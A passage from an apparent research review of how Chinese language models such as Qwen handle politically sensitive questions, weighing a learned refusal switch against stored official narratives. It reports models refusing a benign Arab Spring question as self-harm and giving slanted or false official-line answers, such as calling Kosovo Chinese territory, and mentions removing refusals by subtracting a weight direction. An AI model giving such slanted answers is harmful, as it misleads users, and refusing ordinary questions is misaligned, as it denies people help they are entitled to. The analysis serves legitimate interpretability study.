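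The trend is less clear than Frank's summary suggests. Refusals rose before they fell, and the whole change involves a handful of answers. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies were short scripts that Gemini also tagged as refusal-like. No human checked the perfect slant scores, and AI judges in this study tended to report too much political evasion. Slanted answers were also already the norm for Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest of these models, with Frank's human reviewers finding the official line in 94% of its answers. A safer conclusion is that refusals disappeared while the slant remained, which is consistent with Ozerov's results for recent Chinese models.

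If a model can stop refusing and still give the official line, the official content doesn't depend on the refusal mechanism. Studies that trace or remove refusals may therefore explain less and less of what Chinese models do.

### How a switch and a stored narrative could work together

The evidence for a learned switch is strong for refusals. They depend on topic and language, rounding the weights can be enough to bring them back, and they disappear when researchers subtract a direction that mostly represents the topic. There is also some evidence of a switch for slanted answers, because they often follow the same early stop in reasoning that precedes refusals, and models can classify many of their own false claims as false.

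But even if a switch triggers the official line, the phrases and arguments Qwen uses when it answers a question about Taiwan must be stored somewhere in its weights. They could be stored as a framing feature, which is a single representation of Beijing's view that applies to many subjects, or as separate stock responses for each topic.

One example suggests that official-line answers are stock responses. Herm-an's Workshop (2026), a personal blog, describes a single-author study of Qwen3.5-9B in which the model answered the question "Should Kosovo be recognized as a sovereign nation?" by saying that Kosovo is an integral part of China's territory. China doesn't recognize Kosovo, but it has never claimed it. A feature for Beijing's actual position should have led the model to say that Kosovo is part of Serbia. More likely, the model had learned a sentence for questions about Taiwan or Tibet,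 and the form of the question was enough to trigger it. In the same study, the model refused a question about self-immolation during the Arab Spring as if it were about self-harm, so safety triggers can also be too broad. These isolated cases come from an informal source and only illustrate what such a trigger could do.

Bladon and Bent's experiment is better evidence for a broader narrative, because Qwen 2.5 favored China in routine trade disputes, which no list of forbidden topics would cover. CEIAS likewise found official Chinese messaging in answers about other countries' minorities. But neither study looked inside the models, so a very general habit of answering could explain both results.

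The findings fit best if both explanations are partly right. A model would detect the topic, and a learned mechanism would then select a kind of response, such as a refusal or an answer. If it selected an answer, the model would fill it in with stored official content. Most of the internal evidence is about how models select refusals. Showing that the official content has its own feature would require removing that content while leaving the trigger intact, and none of these experiments has done so.

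Researchers could look for a narrative feature by giving a Chinese model two kinds of prompt. The first, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", may set off the trained response. The second asks for a summary of Beijing's position on Taiwan, which the model can give without any censorship. A narrative feature should be active while the model writes either answer and inactive while it summarizes Taipei's position. A feature that is active only for the first kind of prompt is more likely to be part of the switch.
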